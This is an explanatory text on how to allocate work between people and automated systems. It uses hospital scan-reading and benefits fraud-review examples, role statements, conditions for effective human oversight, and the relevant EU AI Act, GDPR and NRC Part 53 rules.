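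In one example, an automatic device keeps the coolant in a reactor system at a set level. When a small leak begins, the device replaces the lost coolant from the reserves. The operator may notice nothing until an alarm sounds, and then order more flow from reserves that are already exhausted. The device may well hold the level more steadily than the operator could, so a comparison of performance would favor automating the task. The danger is that the operator misses information he would have picked up by controlling the level himself.

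Once the team has a provisional allocation, it tests more strictly whether people can meet the demands of each function, whether the costs, training and procedures are acceptable, whether the operator has enough cognitive support, and whether the job is satisfying. If a function fails, the team sends it back to an earlier step. In their shorter account of the method, Price and Pulliam add that the job should be coherent and fit into a reasonable structure of authority.

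This procedure gives a manager an ordered set of decisions to make, but no formula for making them. Pulliam and colleagues deliberately put no numbers on their ratings of people and machines, because each rating combines many factors that are hard to measure. Experts use their judgement to decide, and the team records its reasons so that others can examine them.

### Roles, scenarios and control over the process

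In 2000, Dearden, Harrison and Wright made the human role an explicit test of whether to consider automating a function completely. Designers first describe the roles in the system and then ask whether the function can be separated from them. In the hospital, sending images from the scanner to the reading room is easy to separate from the radiologist's role, because she can do the rest of her work equally well without thinking about it. Searching the images for blood is not easy to separate, because she comes to know the patient's scan by searching it. Designers can consider complete automation for separable functions. For the others, they propose partial automation and try out the proposals in scenarios, which describe particular situations that people in those roles might face.

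Grote and colleagues approached the problem from factory work. Their KOMPASS method, also published in 2000, contains criteria for judging whether people can really control an automated process. Four of these concern the relationship between the person and the machine:

- **Transparency:** whether the person can understand the process and form a picture of what it will do.
- **Coupling:** how tightly the machine ties the person to a particular time, place or way of working, and whether the person can change this.
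- **Authority:** whether the person or the machine decides what information is available and what the process does.
- **Flexibility:** whether the division of work can change, and who may change it.

These criteria can reveal problems with a role that looks adequate on paper. In the high setting described earlier, the radiologist has ten minutes to object before the tool issues its report, so she has the authority to stop it. But if the tool shows her only "no bleeding", she has little insight into how it reached that answer. The tool's timetable also determines when she must look, so she can't use her authority if she is with another patient for those ten minutes.

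Roth and colleagues reviewed function allocation in 2019 with more autonomous machines in mind. They recommend first analysing the demands of the work and setting out several ways of distributing it between people and machines. The next steps are to examine how the people and machines in each arrangement would depend on one another, in both routine and unexpected conditions, and then to compare the trade-offs between whole arrangements.

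### One combined procedure

None of these authors proposed exactly the sequence below, but their methods fit together well enough to give one.

1. **State the purpose.** Write down what the person is in the system to achieve, as a result for the people it affects. "Sign the reports" describes a duty. "Keep the tool's errors from harming patients" describes a purpose.
2. **List the requirements.** Work out what information, time, skill and authority the person needs to achieve that purpose, with quantities where possible.
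3. **Fix what must stay human.** Keep with people any function that law or policy reserves for them, and any function whose loss would deprive them of something on the list of requirements. A function that separates cleanly from the role can go to whichever performs it better.
4. **Find the weaknesses.** For each function that stays with a person, identify how people are known to fail at it.
5. **Choose an aid for each weakness.** A machine might prepare information, take over part of the task, check the person's work, warn or impose a hold. Comparing capabilities is useful here too, because the aid has to be good at the thing people do badly.
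6. **Check the whole job.** Add up the time it takes, and ask whether the person can still follow the process, stay in practice and use the authority they have on paper.
7. **Test.** Try the arrangement in ordinary and difficult scenarios, and compare it with alternatives, including one without the person. If it fails, return to the step that caused the failure.

The third step differs most from a pure comparison of performance, because the designer asks what the person would lose by giving up a function before asking who performs it better. The first step matters just as much, because every later answer depends on it.

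### The same function, allocated twice

The hospital manager can now use both methods to decide whether the tool may issue reports without a radiologist. Suppose the law permits it and 200 routine head scans a week belong to the class in the earlier worked example. In that class, the tool errs on 3.5% of scans and has an expected cost of 3.5 per scan, while the radiologist errs on 3% and has an expected cost of 4.

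Comparing capabilities gives all 200 scans to the tool, at an expected cost of 700 a week. The radiologist reads none of them.

The combined procedure starts from her purpose, which is to keep the tool's errors from harming patients, including errors that begin after a software update or a change of scanner. To do this, she needs to see a fair sample of the tool's ordinary work, form her own view of each scan, stay in practice, and have the authority to suspend the tool. Suppose the hospital decides that she therefore needs to review at least 20 randomly chosen scans a week.

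The tool reports 180 of the 200 scans, because that work can be separated from her role and the comparison still applies to it. Reporting all 200 is not separable, since a tool that did so would take away both her practice and her evidence.

On the other 20 scans, she may follow the tool's answer if she sees it first, and she may miss a faint bleed. The software can hide the tool's answer until she has recorded her own, and hold the report for a colleague if the two answers differ. At ten minutes each, the 20 scans take 3 hours and 20 minutes a week, which the hospital has to include in her schedule. A trial period would show whether she gets that time.

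If her reading is final and the colleague's occasional help adds no cost, this arrangement has an expected cost of 180 × 3.5 + 20 × 4 = 710 a week. That is 10 more than giving everything to the tool, a difference equal to a tenth of the cost of one error (100).

The sample gives the hospital a chance to discover that the tool has become worse. If the tool's error rate rose from 3.5% to 10%, the sample would contain an average of ten tool errors over five weeks instead of three or four. The radiologist might miss some of them, but without the sample she would see none. At a 10% error rate the tool costs 10 per scan, so moving the other 180 scans back to radiologists would save 6 on each, or 1,080 a week. The sample covers its cost if, about once every two years, it lets the hospital discover such a decline one week earlier.

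These numbers are invented, but the manager can use them to get an answer as definite as "4 against 3.5" and to see which facts would change it. If the tool never deteriorates, or if the hospital would discover a decline just as quickly another way, the only remaining reason for the sample is the practice it gives the radiologist. A designer comparing costs could reach the same allocation by including the value of early discovery, but only after recognising that discovering a decline was part of somebody's job.

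### Objections and replies

Starting from a human role can protect the job of whoever already has it. Pulliam and colleagues treat a labour agreement, like a law, as a reason to require a human to perform a task. They also justify giving the operating crew extra tasks partly by noting that the crew is already there and paid for. A team could use either argument to defend an outdated job.

The procedure partly protects against that. The crew should get an extra task only if they can do it well and it is neither demeaning nor too difficult. If a labour agreement binds the hospital, the designer can record it separately from the requirements of the role, so that nobody later mistakes it for a safety measure. Stating a purpose instead of a job title also helps. In the example, the procedure assigned nine-tenths of the reports to the tool, so it did not simply preserve radiologists' existing work.

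The complaint that everything depends on who defines the role is harder to answer. If the manager decides that the radiologist is there to sign reports promptly, the role requires only a login and a few seconds per scan. The tool can then do all the reading, and that allocation will satisfy the procedure. In the control-room method, the chair of the allocation team makes the final decisions and need not follow the majority. The minimum team consists of the chair, engineers and human-factors specialists, and does not have to include an operator.

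Capability-based allocation has a similar weakness, since somebody has to decide how much weight to give a missed bleed, but that does not excuse the weakness here. A better reply is that people can challenge a written purpose. Patients' representatives can object to "sign the reports promptly" more easily than to a weight hidden in a formula. The people who do the work should also help define the role, because they notice effects that designers miss. The controllers' assistants, for example, could have told the designers of the flight boards about such effects. But workers have an interest in keeping their jobs, so they should not define the role alone.

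The third objection is that the method may keep a person in a role where they make the results worse. This is a serious concern because, in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Suppose the tool improves until it errs on 1% of the routine scans, while the radiologist still errs on 3%. If her reading decides the report for 20 scans a week, the expected errors on those scans rise from 0.2 to 0.6 a week, which adds about 21 errors a year.

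But the radiologist's role only requires her to read the scans, so her reading doesn't have to be final. When she and the tool disagree, the hospital can use the tool's report unless a colleague reviews the disagreement and sides with her. She still gets her practice, the hospital still gets its evidence, and most of her mistakes no longer reach patients. A designer who wrote only "the radiologist reads 20 scans" would miss this option, because it depends on knowing why she reads them.

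That reply does not justify keeping every human role. If tests show that an arrangement without the person causes less harm, including in rare and serious cases, the purpose set out in the first step is a reason to remove the person from that function. Wiener and Curry could not have reached this conclusion about a whole crew, because they assumed there would be one. The combined procedure allows this conclusion, so its final test includes an arrangement without the person.

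Even then, the hospital would still need someone who could withdraw the tool. Pulliam and colleagues give people that kind of control even if a machine would use it better, on the principle that people should have the final say over what they build. Counting errors cannot prove or disprove that principle.

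## Describing the human role and what it requires

The first two steps of the combined procedure, stating the purpose of the human role and listing its requirements, produce a role statement, a short document that designers agree on before they allocate anything and can then use to check each proposed allocation. "A caseworker reviews the system's decisions" is too vague for this purpose because it leaves open what she is looking for, how long she has and what she may do when she finds it.

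### Purposes a person can serve

Policymakers often require a person to take part in an automated decision, but they rarely specify what they want that person to do, according to *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023). The paper defines a "human in the loop" as someone involved in one particular algorithmic decision, and it distinguishes nine roles.

| Role | What the person is there to do |
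|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix wrong results, adapt results to unusual circumstances or counter bias |
| Resilience | Take over from the system or stop it when it breaks down |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision, so that the people it affects can accept or contest it |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the people affected by having a person consider their case |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility |
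| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation |
| Friction | Slow the process down, for example by approving each trade in a high-speed market |
| Warm body | Keep a job |
| Interface | Help people use the system, for example by entering their details or explaining its results |

One person often fills several of these roles, and the stated purpose can hide another. For example, professionals who want to keep their jobs can easily argue that they are needed to correct errors. A designer who accepts this without checking may overlook improving the algorithm instead.

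Correcting errors is often a good reason to involve a person. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used software called MIDAS to find fraud. Without human involvement, it flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, charged those who failed to reply, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93% of these automated fraud findings were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong, so adding a reviewer was far from sufficient. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure how much the reviewers contributed.

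Suppose a similar agency wants a caseworker to review every fraud flag. What she needs depends on whether her job is to correct wrong flags or to justify the resulting charges. Crootof and colleagues point out that someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who justifies decisions needs insight into how the machine reached them but no power to change them.

| | To correct wrong flags | To justify charges |
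|---|---|---|
| Information | Evidence that does not come from the software, such as the employer's original wage report and the claimant's account | The software's grounds for the flag and the rule that the claimant allegedly broke |
| Time | Enough to check the evidence before the charge takes effect | Enough to write an explanation before the claimant's deadline for contesting the charge |
| Authority | Power to hold or cancel the charge | Power to obtain the software's grounds |

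If the agency wants her to correct errors but equips her only to justify charges, she may write a clear explanation of a charge she believes is wrong. If the agency makes the opposite mistake, she can cancel a charge but can't tell other claimants why theirs still stand.

Accountability is a harder purpose to state openly. A person can reasonably answer for a decision if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Without these, she becomes what the researchers Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a system she could not control.

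Crootof and colleagues describe how the captain of the destroyer USS John McCain took the blame after the ship collided with another in 2017, killing ten sailors. He had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode, not knowing that this removed safeguards and allowed steering control to pass between stations without the crew realising. The Navy charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to putting a modified version of the system on its destroyers. One reason to require organisations to write role statements is that few would write that a person's role is to take the blame.

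### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the purpose of oversight and identify four conditions an overseer must meet to achieve it: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The overseer must have an action available that would prevent the harm, know enough to choose it, be able to carry it out and want to do so. A designer can turn each condition into a requirement by deciding what would show that it is not met.

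Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An overseer lacks it if her stop button is broken or if her organisation ignores her decisions by default. The simplest test is to use the power, since a button labelled "cancel" is little evidence that it works. The benefits agency could enter a fictitious claimant with a wrong flag, have the caseworker cancel the charge and check whether the demand for money still goes out.

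Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each intervention would lead to. Operators lacked it during the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Their instruments showed an open valve as closed, and none showed whether water covered the reactor core. To test this condition, the agency could give caseworkers old cases whose correct outcome it now knows, show them only the information they would normally see, and ask whether each flag was right and what they would do about it. If experienced caseworkers all fail on the same cases, the problem is probably the information they receive.

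An overseer has self-control if she can choose any available course of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion, intoxication or the job itself can take this away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that an ordinary person's mind inevitably wanders. Telling people to concentrate harder will not help much. The agency can check for this problem by comparing a caseworker's results on similar cases at the beginning and end of her shift.

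The remaining condition, fitting intentions, requires the overseer to want to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could meet the other three conditions and use them to reject highly ranked applicants of colour. Ordinary incentives can also distort intentions. Overseers who have to file a report whenever they override the system may let doubtful results stand. Nobody can observe intentions directly, but the agency can make confirming a flag as much work as cancelling one and see whether caseworkers then cancel more flags.

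According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. On this view, a liability sponge is both unfairly blamed and a poor safeguard, because she lacks what a person needs both to deserve the blame and to prevent the harm. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of oversight involving a drone crash, suggests that the conditions may also affect one another. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link to the crash, than those with one. The study measured perceptions, so it does not establish that these participants actually knew less.

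Sterz and colleagues derive the four conditions from a conceptual argument rather than an experiment. They use the conditions to organise the human oversight requirements in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which they consider a loose collection. They deliberately leave open how much of each condition is enough. A factory robot might need a stop button, while for an admissions tool it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report the problem. The designer has to set quantities such as minutes per case, which depend on what the oversight has to accomplish.

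### Handover, error detection and synergy

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways oversight can reduce harm. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. She needs an accurate picture of the situation and enough time to take control safely.

In error detection, the system appears to be working, and the overseer must identify inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. Her success depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether she can detect them, and whether the available interventions work. Synergy also requires her to leave correct outputs alone. In its fullest form, synergy means that she and the system do better together than either would alone.

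For example, suppose the benefits software flags 1,000 claims and 100 of the flags are wrong. The caseworker cancels 60 of the wrong flags but also 30 correct ones. That leaves 40 false accusations and 30 missed frauds, or 70 errors, compared with 100 for the software alone. If she would have made 90 errors judging the same claims without the software, the combination achieves synergy.

Now suppose she cancels 80 correct flags instead of 30. She still detects most of the software's errors, but the total rises to 120, more than the software makes alone. Whether she reduces harm depends on how bad each kind of error is. If the agency considers a false accusation three times as bad as a missed fraud, the weighted harm is 100 × 3 = 300 for the software alone and 40 × 3 + 80 = 200 with her review. Her review is then worthwhile even without synergy in the total number of errors.

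The role statement therefore has to specify which errors matter most. It should also not promise synergy without a test, because the combinations Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed did not achieve it on average.

### Sharing requirements between layers

One overseer may be unable to meet every requirement, however well the organisation equips her. The hospital's three timescales of oversight correspond to what Gaube and colleagues call the real-time layer (single outputs), the systemic layer (patterns across many cases) and the compliance layer (legal and contractual obligations).

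Suppose the benefits software wrongly flags 5% of honest seasonal workers but only 1% of other honest claimants. The caseworker cannot discover this because she sees only the claims the software flags. An analyst in the systemic layer, who has the records and outcomes of all claims, can calculate both rates. The caseworker can stop a charge today for a seasonal worker who is due to lose part of Friday's wages, but the analyst's monthly report will not help that worker. If the agency ignores both the caseworker and the analyst, a compliance officer may be able to force it to act.

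A requirement that one person cannot meet can therefore become another person's job. The two then have to share information, and someone has to be responsible for acting on it. Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring system and found that its two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. A role statement should name the person who receives a warning and set a deadline for the response.

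An added layer of oversight, such as a monthly review, cannot undo irreversible harm. If real-time oversight is impossible, the designer may therefore have to restrict what the system can do before anyone uses it. Gaube and colleagues raise this possibility for systems in which many AI components interact.

### Roles for people who use AI agents

AI agents are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and testing software. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role each leaves to the user. The last column of the table below combines controls the paper specifies with requirements that follow from the division of work.

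| User's role | How the work is divided | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs every action, and the agent acts on command | Time and skill to direct the whole task |
| Collaborator | The user and the agent plan and carry out the work together | A shared view of progress, and the ability to edit the agent's work or take it over at any point |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences | Enough background to answer questions about work she has not been following |
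| Approver | The agent involves the user only when it fails, faces a high risk or needs approval | A say in when the agent must ask, and enough evidence to judge each request |
| Observer | The agent plans and does everything | Activity logs and an emergency off switch |

The labels can be confusing because "consultant" refers to the person on the scale by Feng and colleagues, but to the AI on a scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions. On that scale, the AI contributes only when a person calls on it.

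Organisations can use these roles to decide how strictly to control an agent. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts them for this purpose, on the principle that more autonomy demands more rigorous governance. However, the levels are only a partial guide to designing the human role, because they specify how much the user takes part but not why. An approver might be there to catch errors, slow the agent down or take the blame, and she would need different things in each case.

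Sterz and colleagues' conditions help identify where each role is weak. An approver has causal power because the agent waits for her answer. But an approver who clicks "yes" without looking has lost either her knowledge of the situation or her self-control. Feng and colleagues list preventing disengagement and "meaningless approvals" as an open question.

An observer has the opposite difficulty. She may understand from the logs what has gone wrong, but she can only intervene by switching the agent off. That is enough if stopping the agent prevents the harm, but it does not let her correct one wrong payment among thousands or retrieve a message the agent has already sent. If the role is meant to correct individual errors, she or someone in another layer needs finer controls.

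### What overseers said they needed

The requirements so far come from designers and researchers. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked people who had just tried the work. They held four workshops, each with three participants who had graded in either psychology or computer science. The participants were 20 to 32 years old and had hardly ever used AI for grading.

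An AI model had graded answers to university test questions. Participants received two exercises with 41 answers each, along with the points the AI had awarded and a sample solution. They had 20 minutes to check the grading, or less than 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told them that university regulations required a person to oversee the system and find possible errors.

Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their result with the AI's. They later judged this inefficient, and some reported feeling bored, frustrated or useless. One participant said the layout of the answers made them revert to "old habits of grading exams", even though they knew the task was oversight.

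Other approaches were more selective. Some participants checked answers with zero or full points, where they expected the AI to be less reliable, and others looked for students who might have failed because of an AI error. One participant who focused on preventing unjust failures had a more positive experience than the rest of the group. Some chose the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which is a poor way to find serious errors.

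In a second session, the groups designed paper versions of a better interface. From the discussions and designs, Faas and colleagues identified four requirements:

- **Understanding the role:** overseers wanted to know their tasks and responsibilities, and to have an interface that fitted them. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers, because these encouraged people to grade each one.
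- **Understanding the AI:** they wanted to know its strengths, weaknesses and reasons, for example through confidence scores or highlighted passages.
- **Contributing something meaningful:** they wanted to work where they could make a difference, such as on borderline fails.
- **Contact with others:** they wanted to discuss unusual answers with colleagues, and some wanted to talk to the AI as if it were a colleague too.

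A study this small can reveal problems that a designer might not have anticipated, such as a screen layout that draws an overseer back into her old job, but it cannot show how common these problems are among radiologists or caseworkers. It also does not show that the requested features would help people catch more errors, because the researchers analysed participants' experiences and designs rather than their accuracy. Some requests might even do harm, as the researchers warn that a humanlike AI could increase bias and over-reliance.

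Faas and colleagues expect their findings, which fit an established psychological theory of what makes work satisfying, to apply in other fields. That fit is a reason to test the findings elsewhere, but the workshops provide no evidence about other fields. The most useful lesson for a role statement is that telling people they are overseers may not be enough if the screen still presents the work as their former task.

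### A role statement for a benefits caseworker

The example below is for a caseworker who reviews fraud flags before an unemployment agency acts on them. The quantities are invented, and a real agency would have to justify its own.

| Part of the statement | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent people who have not committed fraud from facing a charge or losing money because of a wrong flag |
| Outside the role | Clearing the backlog, defending charges at appeal, and answering for faults that her information could not reveal |
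| Form and layer | Error detection, in real time; a false accusation counts as three times as bad as a missed fraud |
| Information | The claim, the records behind the flag, the employer's original wage report, and the claimant's reply or proof that the notice arrived |
| Time | An average of 30 minutes per flag, with no more than 12 flags a day; an automatic hold on every charge until she decides |
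| Skill | Knowledge of the benefit rules and common data faults, such as a wage report that covers different weeks from the claim; practice on past wrong flags |
| Authority | Cancelling a charge, extending the hold or requesting evidence without a manager's approval |
| Attention | No more than 90 minutes of review without a break or a different task |
| Incentives | No target for charges or cancellations; a note of the same length for either decision |
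| Escalation | If three flags in a week share a fault, she holds all flags of that type and informs the data analyst, who must reply within two working days |
| Work for other layers | The analyst compares error rates between groups of claimants every month; the compliance officer can suspend the software |
| Evidence of success | The number of wrong charges that still reach claimants, which a separate team estimates by re-examining a random sample of closed cases |

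A designer can use these entries to reject a proposal before anyone builds it. For example, a screen that shows only a risk score fails the information requirement, and a button that confirms 50 flags at once conflicts with the requirement to review each flag for half an hour.

The statement also exposes staffing problems. Twelve flags at 30 minutes each take six hours, which leaves two hours of an eight-hour day for breaks, notes and escalations. Over five days, one caseworker can review 60 flags, so an agency that receives 300 flags a week needs five caseworkers.

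If the agency has only two caseworkers, they can review 120 flags a week, and the other 180 will wait with the automatic hold in place. To get through all 300, they would have to cut the average review to 12 minutes. If contacting an employer to check a wage report takes 15 minutes, they would have to skip that check in most cases and would lose much of their ability to recognise a wrong flag. The agency would have to hire more caseworkers, have the software flag fewer claims or drop some cases without charging anyone. If it shortens the reviews instead, it should rewrite the purpose at the top of the statement, because its caseworkers will no longer be able to fulfil the current one.

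## Functions that law and accountability keep with people

Some functions must go to people, however well a machine performs them. For example, the law might require a benefits agency to have a person judge fraud flags, even if software judges them more accurately than its caseworkers. This is mandatory allocation. In their control-room procedure, Pulliam and colleagues placed it before any comparison of performance.

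A rule that a person must perform a function is hard to apply without knowing the reason for the rule. The reason determines what the person has to do, and therefore how much of the surrounding work a machine can take over.

### Reasons for keeping a function with people

One reason to keep some functions with people is that somebody must answer for the outcome. When an automated decision harms someone, a person or an organisation has to explain it, pay compensation and prevent a repeat. A court cannot fine software or strike it off a professional register. Accountability is a good reason for people to decide whether to use a system, what limits to set and when to withdraw it. It is a weaker reason for a person to sign every output, because the hospital can answer for the 180 scans a week that its tool reports alone. A useful test is to ask what the accountable person could have done differently.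 If she could have done nothing, the organisation is blaming her for something she could not control.

Another reason to involve a person is that the affected person may be owed human consideration, which Crootof and colleagues call the dignitary role. Somebody facing a fraud charge can reasonably want a person to hear her account, even if the software makes fewer mistakes. But she might prefer the more accurate software, and a caseworker who reads only the risk score shows her little respect. Letting the software decide unless she asks for a person solves part of this problem. However, that option would not have helped the people in Michigan who never saw the agency's questionnaires. When the consequences are serious, the agency should therefore provide a human hearing without waiting for a request.

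People also have to set the aims of a system and the risks they will accept, because data cannot settle either. In the earlier example, the software made 100 false accusations. With a caseworker's review there were 40 false accusations and 80 missed frauds. If a false accusation is *w* times as bad as a missed fraud, the review reduces harm when

100*w* > 40*w* + 80

which means when *w* is greater than about 1.33. A machine can calculate that threshold and show how the result changes with *w*. Whether a false accusation really is more than 1.33 times as bad is for people to decide, preferably people who answer to the public. Once they have chosen a value, software can apply it to thousands of cases.

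The last common reason is that an overseer should not share the faults of what it oversees. The five models that checked the hospital's head-scan tool all agreed with it on nearly a quarter of its errors, so a machine can be a poor check on another machine. But this reason calls for an independent overseer, and people are not always independent either. A radiologist who looks at the tool's answer first may repeat its mistake, while a machine built on different principles might catch it. The designer has to measure how often the overseer and the system fail on the same cases. If a machine proves more independent than the available people, this is a reason to use the machine. The arguments from accountability, human consideration and the choice of aims do not depend on error rates in this way.

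### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes certain uses in employment, education and border control. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or both.

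The article lists five things the system must enable an overseer to do. The first column below summarizes them, and the other two show how they apply to the division of work.

| The overseer must be able to | What stays with her | What a machine can do to help |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Judging whether unusual behaviour matters | Track error rates and draw attention to changes |
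| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output (automation bias) | Forming her own view of the evidence | Hide the output until she has recorded that view |
| Interpret the output correctly | Working out what it means for this case | Show the evidence and uncertainty behind it |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The decision itself | Carry out the reversal everywhere the output has gone |
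| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Deciding to intervene or stop | Bring the system safely to a halt, or impose an automatic hold while she decides |

Article 14 requires the provider to enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", but for most high-risk systems it does not require a person to approve each output. A system could issue results on its own if an overseer could monitor it and reverse them, and if this arrangement was adequate for the risks. The article therefore keeps the power to monitor and intervene with people but lets the designer decide how often they use it.

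It also leaves open how to tell whether the overseer has these abilities. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is still no clear standard for when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. A training certificate and a stop button would be easy to inspect but would not show that she can recognise an error in time to stop it.

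Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising people's faces from a distance. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A machine can search the images, rank the candidates and show the evidence side by side. It can also block any action until both people have confirmed the match, but it cannot provide either confirmation.

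The second person's value depends on the two verifying the match "separately". Suppose each verifier, working alone, would confirm a wrong match 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both confirm it in 10% × 10% = 1% of cases. If the second verifier sees the first one's answer and accepts half of the first one's mistakes, the figure rises to 5%. Even separate checks may not be fully independent, because both people may see the same blurred image with the same suggested name. The Act's explanatory recital, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the two to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. An organisation that wants the full benefit should therefore choose a second verifier who had no part in the search.

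The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception removes the check from some of the people who most need it.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU planned to start them in August 2026 but postponed them through an amending law, which it adopted on 29 June 2026 according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Mediafax's *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării* reports that systems used in listed areas such as biometrics, education and employment must now comply from 2 December 2027, and systems built into products such as lifts and toys from 2 August 2028.

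### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

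Organisations can try to avoid this rule by having a person make the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited that option in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held and to erase some of it. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough explanation of how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions.

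The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not have that information.

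The judgment also describes Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains. Where an exception permits an automated decision, the person affected must still be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 therefore requires a person to make the decision unless an exception applies. Software may still gather records, check them for inconsistencies and calculate a score, as long as the score does not effectively settle the outcome. If an exception applies, the software may also make the decision, but a person must be available to reconsider it.

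A benefits agency in the EU could use the SCHUFA reasoning to examine its own process. Suppose its caseworkers confirm 990 of every 1,000 fraud flags. They may have investigated each one and found the software right, or they may be approving flags unread. The agency could find out by giving them a sample of cases without the flags and comparing the results. The legal position is less certain than in the credit case, because that judgment concerned a score one organisation passed to another. A law might also authorise the agency to automate fraud detection. But if the flag almost always determines the result, the agency would be unwise to rely on the caseworker's signature as proof that a person decided.

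The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22, and the campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the new version would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a draft from the Council, which represents member states' governments, appeared to have dropped that change. The Council has since agreed on its negotiating position, but Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) notes that talks cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own.

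### Part 53 and safety without human action

Part 53 of the federal regulations, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) new licensing framework for commercial nuclear plants, requires applicants to show where safety depends on people. It does not list the tasks that people must perform. The NRC published the final rule on 30 March 2026, and its corrections took effect on 29 April (NRC, 2026).

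eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires every applicant to submit a function allocation describing how the plant assigns each safety function to human action, automation, active or passive safety features, or inherent characteristics. Inherent characteristics work through physics alone. For example, in many reactors the nuclear reaction slows as the temperature rises. Another section of the rule, *Design requirements*, requires applicants to use the allocation in designing the plant.

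The most important concept is credited human action, an action that the safety analysis relies on. The NRC calls a plant "interaction-dependent" if its operators must act to control an accident, and the applicant must then justify the number and qualifications of its operators with human-factors analyses.

eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* requires a "self-reliant" plant to meet its safety criteria without credited human action. The plant's safety features must not need manual operation when equipment fails, and credible human errors must not be able to disable them. The last condition matters because people still build and maintain the plant. Dickerson and colleagues, for instance, warn that a bypass valve left closed after maintenance could impair a cooling system that otherwise needs no operator.

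Even in a self-reliant plant, people keep some functions. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*, operators must be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately from where they are, and must be qualified to evaluate emergencies and notify the authorities. There must also be enough operators to monitor the reactors continually and maintain "continuity of responsibility" at all times. Automation and physical safety features may control the accident itself, and displays may collect and summarise the plant's condition.

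Part 53 also specifies what some of these displays must show, which gives people information they need to carry out their duty to monitor. For example, a display must directly indicate whether relief and safety valves are open or closed, information that the operators at Three Mile Island lacked.

Morrow and Hughes Green, who work on human factors at the NRC, contrast two kinds of design in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (2026). In one, the operator has only a basic shutdown control. In the other, the plant is highly autonomous, but operators may still have to intervene when something unanticipated happens. This is much more demanding because the operators have to understand what the automation is doing and where its limits are. Giving people a narrow function they can perform may therefore be safer than giving them a broad one beyond their abilities.

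### Green's criticism and Elish's crumple zone

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argues that they require overseers to do things that the evidence suggests people cannot do, such as reliably telling good algorithmic advice from bad, and that they also legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes, and both the agency and the vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong.

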